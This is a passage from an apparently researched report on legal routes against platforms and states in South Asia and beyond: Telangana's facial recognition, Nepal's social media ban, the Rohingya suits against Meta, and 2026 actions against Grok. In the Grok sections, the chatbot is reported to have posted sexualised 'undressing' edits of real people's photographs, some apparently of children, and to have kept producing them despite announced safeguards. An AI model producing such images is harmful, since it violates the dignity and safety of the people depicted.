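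The statement does not explain what makes somebody suspicious enough to photograph. The Internet Freedom Foundation points out that the older prisoners' statute covers only people who have been arrested or convicted. Hyderabad's police commissioner made the defence harder to believe by telling reporters in December 2022 that his force did not use facial recognition, because "it amounts to human rights violation".

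That statement is the last publicly known step in the case. Almost five years after Masood filed the case, there is no public sign of a ruling or an interim order restricting the scans.

A complaint to an official produced more in less than a month. On 28 August 2025 Srinivas Kodali, a privacy activist, complained to Telangana's chief electoral officer that the state was using voters' photographs in its facial recognition software. He attached the answer to Masood's freedom of information request, according to The Reporters' Collective's *Telangana official confirms voter data illegally used*. On 23 September the officer confirmed in a letter that the state had used the voter data for other purposes.

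The state had obtained the data in 2015, when election officials let it link voter records to Aadhaar, the national identity number. The Reporters' Collective's *Top ECI official confirm voter data leak* reports that the Supreme Court stopped the linking that year, but the Election Commission did not make the state delete the data. By 2019 the photographs were in a facial recognition tool that checked whether pensioners were still alive. The letter was an admission, and it is not publicly known whether the state has since deleted the photographs. An NGO that wants a state to stop using data should also ask for a deletion order, as the Kenyan claimants against World did.

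The Internet Freedom Foundation did worse when it petitioned the Supreme Court itself. It and the Criminal Justice and Police Accountability Project challenged a 2022 law that lets police collect more biometric data from prisoners. The court refused to admit the case, according to Biometric Update's *Indian Supreme Court turns away challenges to prisoner biometrics, EC Aadhaar collection*. Rahim notes that two other challenges to the same law are still pending there.

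### Nepal's registration order and the ban

The court order that Nepal's government used to justify blocking Facebook came from a case about insults to judges, and no NGO or platform user had asked for it. In April 2024 the Kathmandu news site Sidhakura.com published recordings that it claimed were evidence of a deal to dismiss more than 400 corruption cases. Two days later the Supreme Court opened a contempt case, with its own deputy registrar as petitioner, according to *Nepal’s top court says all social media, online sites must register* (Ghimire, 2025).

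On 29 September 2024 nine judges ruled that the recordings were false and convicted the publisher, the editor and the man who had supplied them. They also told the government that platforms of "domestic or foreign origin" must register with a competent authority before operating, and that there should be a way to monitor undesirable content. Neither Facebook nor any other large platform was a party, so nobody was there to argue against the order on their behalf.

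The court released the full judgment only on 16 August 2025. By then the government had spent nearly two years trying to make platforms register under a directive it had issued in 2023. According to JURIST's *Nepal blocks 26 social media platforms in historic crackdown* (2025), the directive also required platforms to have a local office and a person to handle complaints. NGOs elsewhere ask for both. Meta and others had refused to register, so the ministry cited the new judgment and gave them seven days to comply.

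On 3 September, a day before the ban, two Supreme Court judges ruled on separate petitions filed in 2020 by lawyers and an official of a cable television federation. The petitions opposed foreign advertising on unlicensed apps and social media, which presumably compete with the federation's members. The judges told the government to ban or regulate such broadcasts and to make the necessary laws, according to Kantipur's *Supreme Court order banning foreign broadcasters including OTT apps without permission* (2025).

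On 4 September the government ordered a block on 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Bahab (2025), in *Nepal government misinterprets Supreme Court order to ban social media platforms*, identifies where it went beyond the contempt judgment:

- The judges wanted a law on registration. The ministry relied on its own directive, which parliament had never passed.
- They wanted a regulator like the Press Council, which oversees journalists. The ministry made itself the regulator.
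- They did not order the government to block anyone.

Chief Justice Prakash Man Singh Raut, one of the nine, later said the same in an interview reported in Republica's *SC did not order social media shutdown*. Nepal's human rights commission found in 2026 that the ban violated free expression because it was based on an executive directive instead of legislation.

The chief justice's account leaves out the court's own part in this. The court had ordered platforms to register before operating, which implies that unregistered platforms may not operate. New Business Age's *Supreme Court Refuses to Register Writs Against Social Media Ban* (2025) reported that when lawyers challenged the ban, the court refused to register their petitions because the ban followed the judges' order and so nobody could annul it. Kantipur's *Supreme Court dismisses ten writs related to social media at once* (2025)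 counted ten petitions. Less than two weeks earlier, one of the court's judges had ordered the government to explain its July ban on Telegram. The court could have demanded the same explanation for the 26 platforms.

Protesters filled the streets of Kathmandu on 8 September, and the police opened fire. The next day rioters burned parliament and other government buildings, the ministry withdrew the ban and the government collapsed. Nepal News reports that an official inquiry documented 22 deaths on the first day and 54 on the second. Security forces shot 20 of the 54, and the others died in arson and rioting. Human Rights Watch also counts at least 76 dead in *Nepal* (2026) and considers most of the killings unlawful. The ban triggered the protests, but they were also caused by years of anger among young Nepalis over corruption and economic hardship.

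The ban also failed to get the largest platforms to register. TikTok, Viber and three smaller services had registered, according to the Internet Society's *Content blocking in Nepal, 3 September 2025* (2025), but there is no sign that Meta did so during the five-day ban. Because Nepal is a small market, it could block Facebook more easily than it could make the company open an office there.

### NGO cases in Pakistan and Bangladesh

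Pakistan blocked YouTube in September 2012 over a video that mocked the Prophet Muhammad, after the Supreme Court ordered officials to block the offensive material. Bytes for All, a Pakistani digital rights NGO, asked the Lahore High Court in January 2013 to lift the block. The judges held many hearings but left the block in place, partly because of the Supreme Court's order. The government lifted it in January 2016 through an arrangement with Google that the NGO had no part in. Google had launched a Pakistani version of YouTube, and the telecoms regulator said it could now ask the company directly to restrict videos for users in Pakistan.

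In June 2021 the Law and Life Foundation, an NGO, petitioned Bangladesh's High Court to ban two online games, PUBG and Free Fire, and video apps including TikTok, which it blamed for harming young people. In August the judges ordered the government to remove the games for three months, and the telecoms regulator blocked them within days, for adults as well as children. The apps stayed available.

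### Confining the order

There is a lot of evidence in this region for the objection that legal tools against platforms also serve censors. Nepal's ministry responded to an order to make a law by imposing a ban, and India's ministry extended its removal deadlines to all content. Governments tend to block or delete because that is quicker and easier than writing a careful statute.

Judges can limit what they order, and some do. When the Indian politician Raghav Chadha sued in 2026 over AI-generated videos and images of himself, the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of six vulgar posts but refused to ban satire about him, according to RawLaw's *Delhi High Court Declines to Ban AI-Generated Political Criticism of Raghav Chadha* (2026). But that was a private suit about particular posts. A judge who tells a ministry to regulate an industry has no specific posts to rule on, so the limits have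 to be in the order's wording.

Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Deputy Registrar of the Supreme Court vs. Sidhakura.com & Others* (2026) points out that the Nepali judges did not require monitoring to be proportionate, meaning no more restrictive than its purpose needs. A petitioner can ask for that and more in the draft order it gives the court:

1. The government may act only through legislation, after public consultation.
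2. It may not block a whole service to enforce the order.
3. A body independent of ministers decides on removals, and users can appeal.
4. The government must report back to the court before any new measure takes effect.

Indian judges already keep some cases open and make officials report at intervals, a practice called continuing mandamus. The Delhi judges similarly supervised the deepfake committee's timetable, but left the content of the rules to the ministry. An NGO could also invite a free-expression group to join the case, so that the court hears free-speech objections.

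These limits work only if judges are willing to enforce them against the government. In Nepal, the court turned away the people who tried to have them enforced. Petitions like Masood's and Rahim's avoid this problem because they ask the state to stop doing something and give it no new power. An NGO that doubts its judges' independence should keep to that kind of case, and take complaints about a platform's content to the company or a regulator.

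## Taking the claim to the company's home country

Rohingya survivors of the 2017 killings had no safe court at home. The army that drove them out of Myanmar seized the government in 2021, and most survivors live in camps in Bangladesh without citizenship. So they pursued Meta in countries where it has its headquarters or large offices. None of their four attempts has yet produced money, schools or a ruling against the company.

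| Route | Who used it | Started | What they want | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US class action | Refugees living in the US | December 2021 | At least $150 billion | Dismissed; rehearing requested |
| British claim | A London law firm | December 2021 | Compensation | No sign that it reached a court |
| Complaint under the OECD guidelines | 16 young refugees in Bangladesh | December 2021 | Schools in the camps | No known outcome |
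| Complaint to the US securities regulator | One refugee, with three NGOs | January 2025 | An investigation | No public response |

### When to leave

Meta's money is in the United States, so a claimant who wins there doesn't need a court in another country to enforce the judgment. Meta also can't argue in California that the court has no power over it, as it did in Kenya. Before an American trial, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question witnesses under oath, which gives a claimant far more than The Gambia got from Facebook through a separate request. Lawyers for injured people often work for a share of the winnings, and the loser doesn't normally pay the winner's lawyers.

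A claimant who sues in the United States has to accept American law, including its immunity for platforms and its deadlines. Refugees without passports may have to testify by video. The judge can also decline the case if a court elsewhere is much better placed to hear it, so a company could argue in Nairobi that the case belongs in California, then argue the opposite in California. To guard against this, the claimant should ask the judge to make any dismissal conditional on the company accepting the foreign court's jurisdiction.

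Suing in the company's home country makes most sense when the claimant's own courts are closed to them or controlled by whoever did the harm. Kenya's moderators were probably right to sue at home, because Kenya's constitution binds private companies and their witnesses were in Nairobi. Suing in both countries is risky, since a final defeat in one may prevent the same people from suing over the same facts in the other.

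### The class action in California

The law firms Edelson and Fields filed the American suit, and lawyers sent a parallel legal notice to Meta's London office, according to ITPro's *Facebook hit with $150 billion lawsuit over Myanmar hate speech*. The first claimant, who is anonymous, fled Myanmar after the military detained her father in 2012. She asked for $150 billion, about three quarters of Meta's revenue in 2025.

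Her lawyers treated Facebook as a defective product. *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson, 2026), the main appeal opinion, summarises their account. Meta arranged for phone companies to sell handsets in Myanmar with Facebook already installed. From 2009 its software promoted posts that drew many reactions, and hateful posts drew the most. People who wrote hateful posts saw the likes and comments and wrote more. Users could post in Burmese but could report a post only in English.

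The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let the claimants rewrite their complaint, then dismissed it for good in 2024. She held that they had missed a two-year time limit, MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reported. Even counted from March 2018, when UN investigators publicly blamed Facebook, the limit would have expired in March 2020, 21 months before the suit. An NGO considering an American case should ask a US lawyer about the deadline within months of the harm. It can also ask the company to sign an agreement that pauses the deadline while the two sides negotiate.

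On 28 April 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, upheld the dismissal for a different reason, the immunity in Section 230. Goldman (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the trial court had never mentioned Section 230 and that the judges could have relied on the time limit alone. Meta had raised the immunity in both courts, so the judges were entitled to consider it. But a ruling on the time limit would have hurt only people who sued late, whereas this one binds every federal trial court in the states where most large AI companies have their headquarters.

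In May 2026 the claimants asked for a rehearing by 11 of the court's judges (MediaPost, *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*). Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). No decision on the request is publicly known. If the court grants the rehearing, the claimants will still have to get the ruling on the time limit overturned.

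### Section 230 and recommendation algorithms

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A claim fails, however serious the harm, if judges find that the defendant is an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher, and that somebody else provided the content.

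The dispute in the Rohingya case was over the second and third questions. The judges held that choosing which posts to show people is a publisher's work, even when software does it. They also held that Facebook's software had not helped make the posts unlawful, because it promoted anything popular and did not treat posts against the Rohingya differently.

All three judges nevertheless wrote that the earlier rulings they had to follow stretch Section 230 too far. Without those rulings, Marsha Berzon and William Fletcher would not have applied the law's immunity to this suit. Ryan Nelson wanted to wait for a case about modern personalised recommendations, because he thought the 2009 software was too simple. Berzon replied that the complaint also described recommendations based on users' interests. Nelson doubted that the claimants could win even without the immunity, because American product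 law mostly concerns physical goods.

Courts elsewhere in the country disagree with one another:

- In 2024 the Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok after it recommended videos of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.
- In 2025 the Fourth Circuit ruled by two votes to one that Section 230 protected Facebook's recommendations to the gunman who killed worshippers at a church in Charleston, according to MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the family's appeal, as Curley (2025), in *Justices Won't Revive Church Shooting Claims Against Meta*, reported.
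- The highest court of Massachusetts held that Section 230 does not stop the state from suing Meta over its design features. Meta asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to take up that case, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026), and filed Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) in a similar one from Nevada.

Until the Supreme Court decides whether Section 230 covers recommendations, it matters where a claim is filed. The Third Circuit includes Delaware, where many American technology companies are incorporated, as Meta was when the Rohingya sued. An NGO with a claim about recommendations could file there, although the company would probably ask the judge to move the case to California.

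### Claims that can get past the immunity

The Rohingya claimants had a better argument in their complaint, which said that Facebook's tools for reporting posts were only in English. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 doesn't bar a claim over a platform's poor reporting tools, because a company can improve them without having to monitor what users write. But the claimants' lawyers mentioned the English-only tools just once in their opening brief on appeal and left them out of their reply to Meta, so the judges treated the argument as abandoned.

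On 3 November 2026 the same court, the Ninth Circuit, allowed such a claim in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc*. A victim of sex trafficking may continue suing over Instagram's reporting tools, but not over its algorithms, its lack of age checks or its failure to warn users. The ruling is not a precedent, and the trial judge must still decide whether California law recognises the claim. Even so, this is probably the best claim to bring in California for people who could not report a post in Burmese or Amharic. They would have to show that a working tool would have got the post removed in time, so dated records of their attempts to report it are valuable evidence.

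A claimant who gets past Section 230 can now expect fewer delays. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a company denied Section 230 immunity must generally wait until the case ends to appeal (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*, 2026). EPIC, an American privacy group, supported the claimants. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services of all sizes will have to fight long, costly lawsuits over what their users say. That is a reasonable worry for a small forum, which may delete lawful posts to avoid the expense, but Meta can afford the lawyers.

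The Rohingya claimants also asked the Californian court to apply Myanmar's law on platforms instead of Section 230. Their expert found no Myanmar case about a social media company, and the two statutes he cited did not deal with platforms as publishers. The judges accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting its people, but found too little basis for it in the country's written law. A Brazilian claimant could point to much clearer law at home. But Judge Nelson argued separately that state rules can never put a foreign law ahead of a federal one, and he would probably persuade other judges. The other two judges did not decide that point, and internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* notes that future claimants could try again.

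The foreign location of the harm does not help claimants either. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Doe v. Meta and the Future of the Communications Decency Act* explains that the Ninth Circuit had earlier looked at where the immunity takes effect, which is the American courtroom. The Supreme Court set aside that ruling in 2023 without deciding this point.

Section 230 seems to protect a company much less when its own AI generates the text or images, because the law covers only information from someone else and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Character.AI, a chatbot company, relied mainly on free speech when a Florida mother sued it over her son's suicide, and in 2025 a judge let most of her case proceed. A company could still argue that the user supplied the request or the photograph, or that the chatbot was repeating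 a web page, and American appeal courts have not settled how far such arguments can succeed. Someone defamed or harmed by a chatbot therefore has a better chance in an American court than someone harmed by a recommended post.

### The request for schools

Refugees in the Bangladeshi camps first asked Facebook for something much smaller, education facilities costing about $1 million. Their youth groups spent three months preparing the proposal, which UUSC (2022), an American human rights organisation, calls a modest request. Meta earned about $1 million every three minutes in 2025. Facebook refused, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy, although the refugees had asked for the money as compensation.

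On 9 December 2021, 16 of the Rohingya refugees complained to Ireland's national contact point, with help from the NGO Victim Advocates International. National contact points are government offices that hear complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries. According to OECD Watch, an NGO network that tracks these complaints, the refugees said that Facebook had failed to check the risks of its business in Myanmar, contributed to the abuses and given the victims no remedy. They wanted mediation that would lead Facebook to pay for schools. People vs Big Tech's *Rohingya Youth Take Complaint Against Facebook Over Human Rights Violations* (2021) adds that they wanted the money to come from Facebook's 2017 profits, at least those it made in Myanmar.

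The refugees had good reason not to rely on the Californian case. It covered only Rohingya in the United States, and a court could award damages but was unlikely to order anyone to build a school.

A complaint to a contact point normally goes through these steps:

1. The complainant writes to the office in the country where the harm happened or, if that country has none, in the company's home country. About 50 governments have such an office, including those of Brazil, Colombia and Egypt, but not Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India or Bangladesh.
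2. The office takes about three months to decide whether the complaint is serious and concerns the company. It can accept one even if a lawsuit is pending.
3. It offers mediation, which the company may decline.
4. It publishes a statement that records any agreement. If there is none, it usually makes recommendations. Some offices, such as the British one, also say whether the company broke the guidelines.
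5. Some offices check a year or so later what the company has done.

The guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies and carry no penalties, so a contact point cannot force a company to do anything. It usually sits in a ministry and has no power to fine anyone, demand documents or summon witnesses.

Ireland probably seemed a sensible choice because, until 2018, users outside the United States and Canada had their contract with Facebook's Irish company. But on 1 June 2022 the Irish office passed the complaint to the American office in the State Department. OECD Watch records nothing after that. The transfer probably weakened the complaint, since the American office does not rule on whether a company has broken the guidelines. A future complainant should ask the first office, before filing, whether it will keep the case.

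Other statements have sometimes helped complainants get a remedy. In 2014, NGOs complained in Australia about ANZ, a bank that had lent money to a Cambodian sugar company accused of driving families off their land. The contact point criticised the bank in 2018, and in 2020 ANZ agreed to give up its gross profit from the loan to help the families. That is close to what the Rohingya refugees asked of Facebook. But when the British contact point criticised the spyware maker Gamma International in 2015, the company faced no penalty. A statement works best against a company with a reputation to protect, such as a high-street bank, and when campaigners keep pressing after it comes out. The procedure is free and needs no lawyer, so it suits a group that wants a negotiated remedy and is prepared to get nothing.

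### The complaint to the securities regulator

In January 2025 Maung Sawyeddollah, who had fled his village as a teenager, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Meta had misled its investors about Myanmar. Amnesty International, Victim Advocates International and the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal NGO, wrote the complaint, which asks the SEC to open a formal investigation (Amnesty International, 2025).

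Open Society Justice Initiative says that activists who began warning Meta in 2013 told it a genocide was coming, and that investors had asked about human rights. If Meta told investors that all was well, it may have broken securities law. A securities claim avoids Section 230 because it concerns Meta's own statements.

But the SEC generally has only five years to seek a fine, and the main events date from 2017. It also protects investors, so any penalty would go to them or to the US Treasury. Whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of a penalty above $1 million, so Sawyeddollah might receive money, though the camps would not. The SEC doesn't usually say whether it is investigating, and there is no public sign that it has acted.

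### Working with a foreign partner

Few NGOs or refugees can run cases like these alone. In the Kenyan suits against Meta, the British group Foxglove provides money, lawyers, research and contacts with the foreign press, while Kenyan lawyers argue in court. Victim Advocates International similarly took the Rohingya students' request to Ireland.

Critics worry that whoever funds a case will set its aims. A foreign NGO may want a famous precedent against Meta, while its client wants unpaid wages and would accept a confidential settlement. The NGO may also choose a defendant because its donors have heard of it, or leave when a grant ends. Governments can dismiss a foreign-funded case as foreign interference. The Rohingya cases give some support to the worry about aims, because an SEC investigation would suit groups that campaign for corporate accountability better than a student who needs a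 classroom.

Supporters of such partnerships reply that the claimants usually start the dispute. The Rohingya youth groups had asked Facebook for schools before anyone filed a complaint in Ireland, and the complaint contained the same request. Motaung's demand for better mental health care came from his own work. Refugees have also spoken for themselves, as Sawyeddollah did in Amnesty International's *Time for Meta to pay reparations to Rohingya* (2023), where he invited Mark Zuckerberg to spend a night or two in the camp. Lawyers must follow their clients' instructions whoever pays them, and without foreign money there would often be no case.

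That last point is a good reason to accept help, but it doesn't settle who decides whether to settle if the company offers money. The partners should agree on that in writing before they file. The client should have the final say on any settlement, with advice from a lawyer who doesn't depend on the funder. The agreement should also cover who keeps the evidence, who speaks to the press, who pays if the court awards costs to the company, and how much notice the funder must give before it withdraws.

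In South Asia, the local NGO also has to check whether it may accept the foreign partner's money. India requires a licence to receive foreign donations, and Bangladesh requires official approval for projects that use them. If the government is a defendant, as it usually is in Indian cases about AI, the foreign partner may do better to pay directly for research or an American lawyer and let the local group fund its own case.

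## One harm, several countries: responses to Grok's sexualised images in 2026

Moxii Africa complained in its letters of demand that users of X were telling Grok to undress people in photographs. In January 2026, governments and NGOs in several countries took different routes against Grok within weeks of each other, whereas the Rohingya refugees had tried one route after another against Meta. The responses are easier to compare than most because the product and the harm were the same everywhere.

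### The feature and how many images it made

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, announced that X users could have Grok edit any picture posted on the platform. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly. xAI's separate image generator, Grok Imagine, had included a "spicy" mode for sexual content since 2025, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA* (2026).

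The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the NGO that X had sued in 2023. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. Scaling up the result, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in those 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, and that 23,338 of them appeared to depict children.

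The second figure is imprecise. It implies that CCDH found only about 100 such images in its sample, so the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. Judging whether somebody in a picture is under 18 adds more uncertainty. Sampling error affects the 3 million total much less, but that total depends heavily on what counts as "sexualised".

The European NGO AI Forensics ran a separate study, also of 20,000 images. *Grok sem limites*, a Portuguese translation of the study published by Idec, covers 25 December to 1 January, which includes only the first few days of the new feature. Using a Google AI model, AI Forensics estimated that 53% of the images showed people wearing very little, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The study also found 30 images of girls or very young women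 in scant or see-through clothing, a rate less than a third of CCDH's for children. Brazilians had particular reason to worry because Portuguese was the third most common language in the messages that mentioned Grok.

Neither study could show whether the person in a picture had consented, and some users had surely asked Grok to edit their own photographs. Both also missed images that people made privately in the Grok app. Early press estimates were much lower, and Brazil's ANPD was still citing one image a minute on 20 January, two days before CCDH published.

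### The first three months

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Musk announces the editing feature |
| 2 January 2026 | India's IT ministry sends X a notice |
| 3 January | Malaysia's communications regulator sends its first notice |
| 4 January | xAI tightens its filters against sexual images of children, by its own account |
| 9 January | X restricts image generation to paying users |
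| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
| 12 January | The British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X announces limits on images of real people in revealing clothing; Idec complains to the ANPD |
| 16 January | Instituto Alana complains to the ANPD |
| 20 January | Brazilian authorities send X a joint recommendation; X later gives this as the latest date by which its limits applied worldwide |
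| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block, with conditions |
| 4 February | The Dutch NGO Offlimits sends a letter of demand |
| 11 February | Brazilian authorities find X's measures inadequate and issue orders |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam judge rules for Offlimits |

X announced two changes on 14 January, which press reports often merged. Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothing, for any user. X would also stop people from generating such images of real people through Grok on X, but only in places where the law forbids them. X did not name those places. Four weeks later, it was still unclear where the limits were in force, according to *Brazil gives Elon Musk's X five days to fix Grok AI* (2026), an AFP report published by Firstpost.

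The limits also failed to block some sexualised content. On 16 January The Guardian reported that its journalists had used Grok to make videos of fully clothed real women stripping to bikinis, and had posted one on X without any moderator stepping in. In another press test on 20 January, Grok still produced sexualised images privately on request.

### India, Malaysia and Indonesia

India's IT ministry wrote to X on 2 January, the same day that a member of parliament, Priyanka Chaturvedi, complained to the minister. The ministry told X to review Grok, remove the unlawful images and report back, and warned that X could otherwise lose its legal protection for what users post. Indian officials said afterwards that X had admitted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. Removing existing images didn't stop Grok from making more.

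Malaysia's regulator asked for safeguards in the product itself in notices sent on 3 and 8 January. X's answers relied mainly on users reporting bad images, so the regulator blocked Grok on 11 January. Indonesia had blocked it the day before, without a comparable public exchange of letters.

Malaysia restored access after 12 days, saying that X had added safeguards, and Indonesia did so after 22 days, once X had sent it written commitments. These results would be impressive if the blocks caused them, especially for Malaysia, which has about 35 million people and can't bring in much of X's revenue. But X says that its safeguards applied everywhere by 20 January, so Malaysia may have received only what X was giving every other country.

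Blocking also deprived Malaysians and Indonesians of the whole chatbot, including its answers to ordinary questions, although anyone with a VPN could get round the block. The worry about censorship applies here too, since both governments restrict political speech online. But these blocks were far narrower than Nepal's ban on 26 platforms, covering only one product, and the governments lifted them within weeks.

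No NGO is publicly known to have prompted any of the three governments' actions. An NGO in those countries could have helped afterwards by testing whether the safeguards worked.

### Brazil

Idec wrote on 12 January to a government committee on children's rights online, then complained to the ANPD on 14 January. It asked for the immediate suspension of all Grok features that use real people's data. Instituto Alana followed on 16 January.

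The ANPD would probably have acted without the NGOs' complaints, although Idec later presented the authorities' response as the result of its complaint. According to its technical note on the case, the agency was already monitoring Grok and had been running its own tests since 9 January (ANPD, 2026). It had also received complaints from Erika Hilton, a member of congress, on the same day as Idec's, and from the president's communications office. The NGOs' complaints added legal arguments and public pressure.

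The ANPD's tests are a useful model because they were cheap and lawful. Staff used free versions of the tools and photographs of a colleague, and avoided images of children. When they asked for a nude picture of a named person without supplying a photograph, Grok blurred the result and would not remove the blur. When they uploaded a real photograph, it changed the colleague's clothes and put the person in an intimate, sexualised setting. However, the staff had tested two web addresses, and the note does not make clear which one produced the second result, so X could have challenged that result.

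The agency also had X's earlier statements from a separate inquiry into the use of posts to train Grok. X had told the agency that the security risks were minimal, and the safeguards it described covered only text. The agency added that app stores rated the Grok app as suitable for ages 12 and up.

On 20 January three authorities wrote to X's Brazilian subsidiary together. The joint recommendation by MPF, Senacon and ANPD (the federal prosecutors, the national consumer office and the data protection agency) asked X to do five things:

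1. Stop Grok at once from making sexualised images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent, in every version of the product.
2. Set up a procedure within 30 days to find and delete the images already on X.
3. Enforce its own rules against such content, suspend the accounts responsible, and report on this every month.
4. Give people a working way to complain about fake images of themselves.
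5. Write a data protection impact assessment for the feature.

X had until 27 January to confirm the first step and provide a timetable for the rest. The authorities listed the penalties it could face if it refused, including those in Brazil's internet law, which allows fines of up to 10% of a group's Brazilian revenue and the suspension of a service. X had reason to take these penalties seriously, because Brazil's Supreme Court had blocked it for more than five weeks in 2024.

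Three of the authorities' legal arguments could work elsewhere. The ANPD held that a fake image of an identifiable person is personal data, so data protection law covers it even if the person has never used X. IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil* suggests this reading may matter well beyond Grok. The authorities also argued that X co-authored the images because its own software made them, so it could not claim the protection that hosts have for other people's posts. Finally, X's published rules already banned such images, so offering a tool that made them could be misleading advertising under consumer law.

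By acting jointly, the authorities also avoided the argument Meta raised in Nigeria, that a complaint belongs with some other regulator. But the recommendation did not bind X. The ANPD's own staff had proposed ordering X to act immediately if joint action proved impossible. In 2024 the agency had used its power to stop Meta's AI training within days of Idec's complaint, whereas this time X got three more weeks.

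AFP reported that X replied that it had removed thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. On 11 February the three authorities found this inadequate because X had supplied no evidence that its safeguards worked, and officials' tests indicated that Grok was still producing the images. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*, the ANPD and the consumer office then ordered X to stop Grok from making them and to send proof within five business days. The prosecutors required monthly reports with figures for removed content and suspended accounts.

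No fine over Grok is publicly known. In August, ANPD (2026) left Grok out of a new inquiry into AI-made intimate images because its enforcement case against X was already under way. This suggests that the case was still open seven months after the complaints.

Two presidential decrees of 20 May 2026 led to the new inquiry. They set out platforms' duties and bar using AI to create or alter intimate images of other people. The Grok scandal was presumably one reason for them. The ANPD planned to question the makers of seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, along with Apple's and Google's app stores. It would then add enough smaller apps to cover at least 95% of Brazilian downloads. Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reports that in late November the agency, the justice ministry and the federal police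 were still checking platforms' safeguards.

NGOs contributed most clearly to this inquiry. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, had researched deepfake apps with the Peruvian organisation Situada and sent the results to the ANPD. The agency records that it used their research, along with a list from the justice ministry, to decide which apps to examine. The two groups influenced that decision without suing or formally accusing any company.

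### Offlimits in Amsterdam

Offlimits, a foundation that works against online sexual abuse, sued in a rich country with strong courts. It wrote to xAI, X Corp and X's Irish company on 4 February, telling them to stop making and spreading images that undress people and child sexual abuse material. The companies did not answer. On 19 February it asked the court for an urgent hearing, and five days later it served the summons.

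The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March. They "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok allowed such images and invited Offlimits to a meeting on 9 March. At the meeting Offlimits said that its tests showed otherwise, and the lawyers asked for the account, tool, prompts, dates and results. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. It sent its examples on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

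On 26 March the judge ruled for Offlimits. In a few pages, Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) settles the questions that have held up the Kenyan cases against Meta. The EU's data protection law lets people sue a company where they live, and xAI's own privacy policy named it as the company responsible for the data of people in the Netherlands. The remaining claims against the American companies were so closely connected that the judge could hear them too. Dutch law also allows a foundation to sue for others if it has first tried to settle the matter by talking. The companies argued that Offlimits had not tried hard enough, but the judge pointed to their failure to answer the February letter of demand, which therefore helped Offlimits win.

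Offlimits had little evidence, but it was enough because in an urgent case the judge needed only reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards worked. Offlimits relied mainly on one video, made on the day the companies repeated their denial. It also had a sexualised picture of a fictional girl who it said looked about 14, but the judge did not decide whether that picture was illegal. The companies had created much of the doubt themselves by first calling such images impossible and then telling the court that no system could guarantee 100% compliance.

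The judge made these orders:

- xAI must not make or spread undressing images of people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, or child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands;
- X may not offer Grok on its platform while xAI is in breach;
- each of the three companies must explain to Offlimits in writing how it has complied;
- each must pay €100,000 for every day of breach, up to €10 million.

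The companies also had to pay Offlimits €2,226.57 in legal costs, probably far less than the case cost to run. It is unclear whether they have appealed or paid any penalty.

The first order could have effects well beyond the Netherlands because it protects people who live there, wherever the user who uploads the photograph is. A face doesn't show where somebody lives, so the only safe way to comply is to block such images of everyone. The judge applied the same protection to X Corp, which does not serve Dutch users, because a Dutch victim suffers the harm in the Netherlands. A claimant in Nairobi or Bogotá could ask for an order in the same terms, protecting Kenyan or Colombian residents rather than applying only to users in the country.

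### X's and xAI's defence

The companies' main argument everywhere has been that users are to blame. In Amsterdam they described Grok as a tool with which users make images. In July xAI sued a Grok user over sexual deepfakes of children. *xAI de Musk processa usuário do Grok por criar ‘deepfakes’ sexuais* (Souza, 2026) describes this as the first case of its kind by an AI company. In November the US states of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and the company again said that users had broken its terms, according to Folha de S.Paulo.

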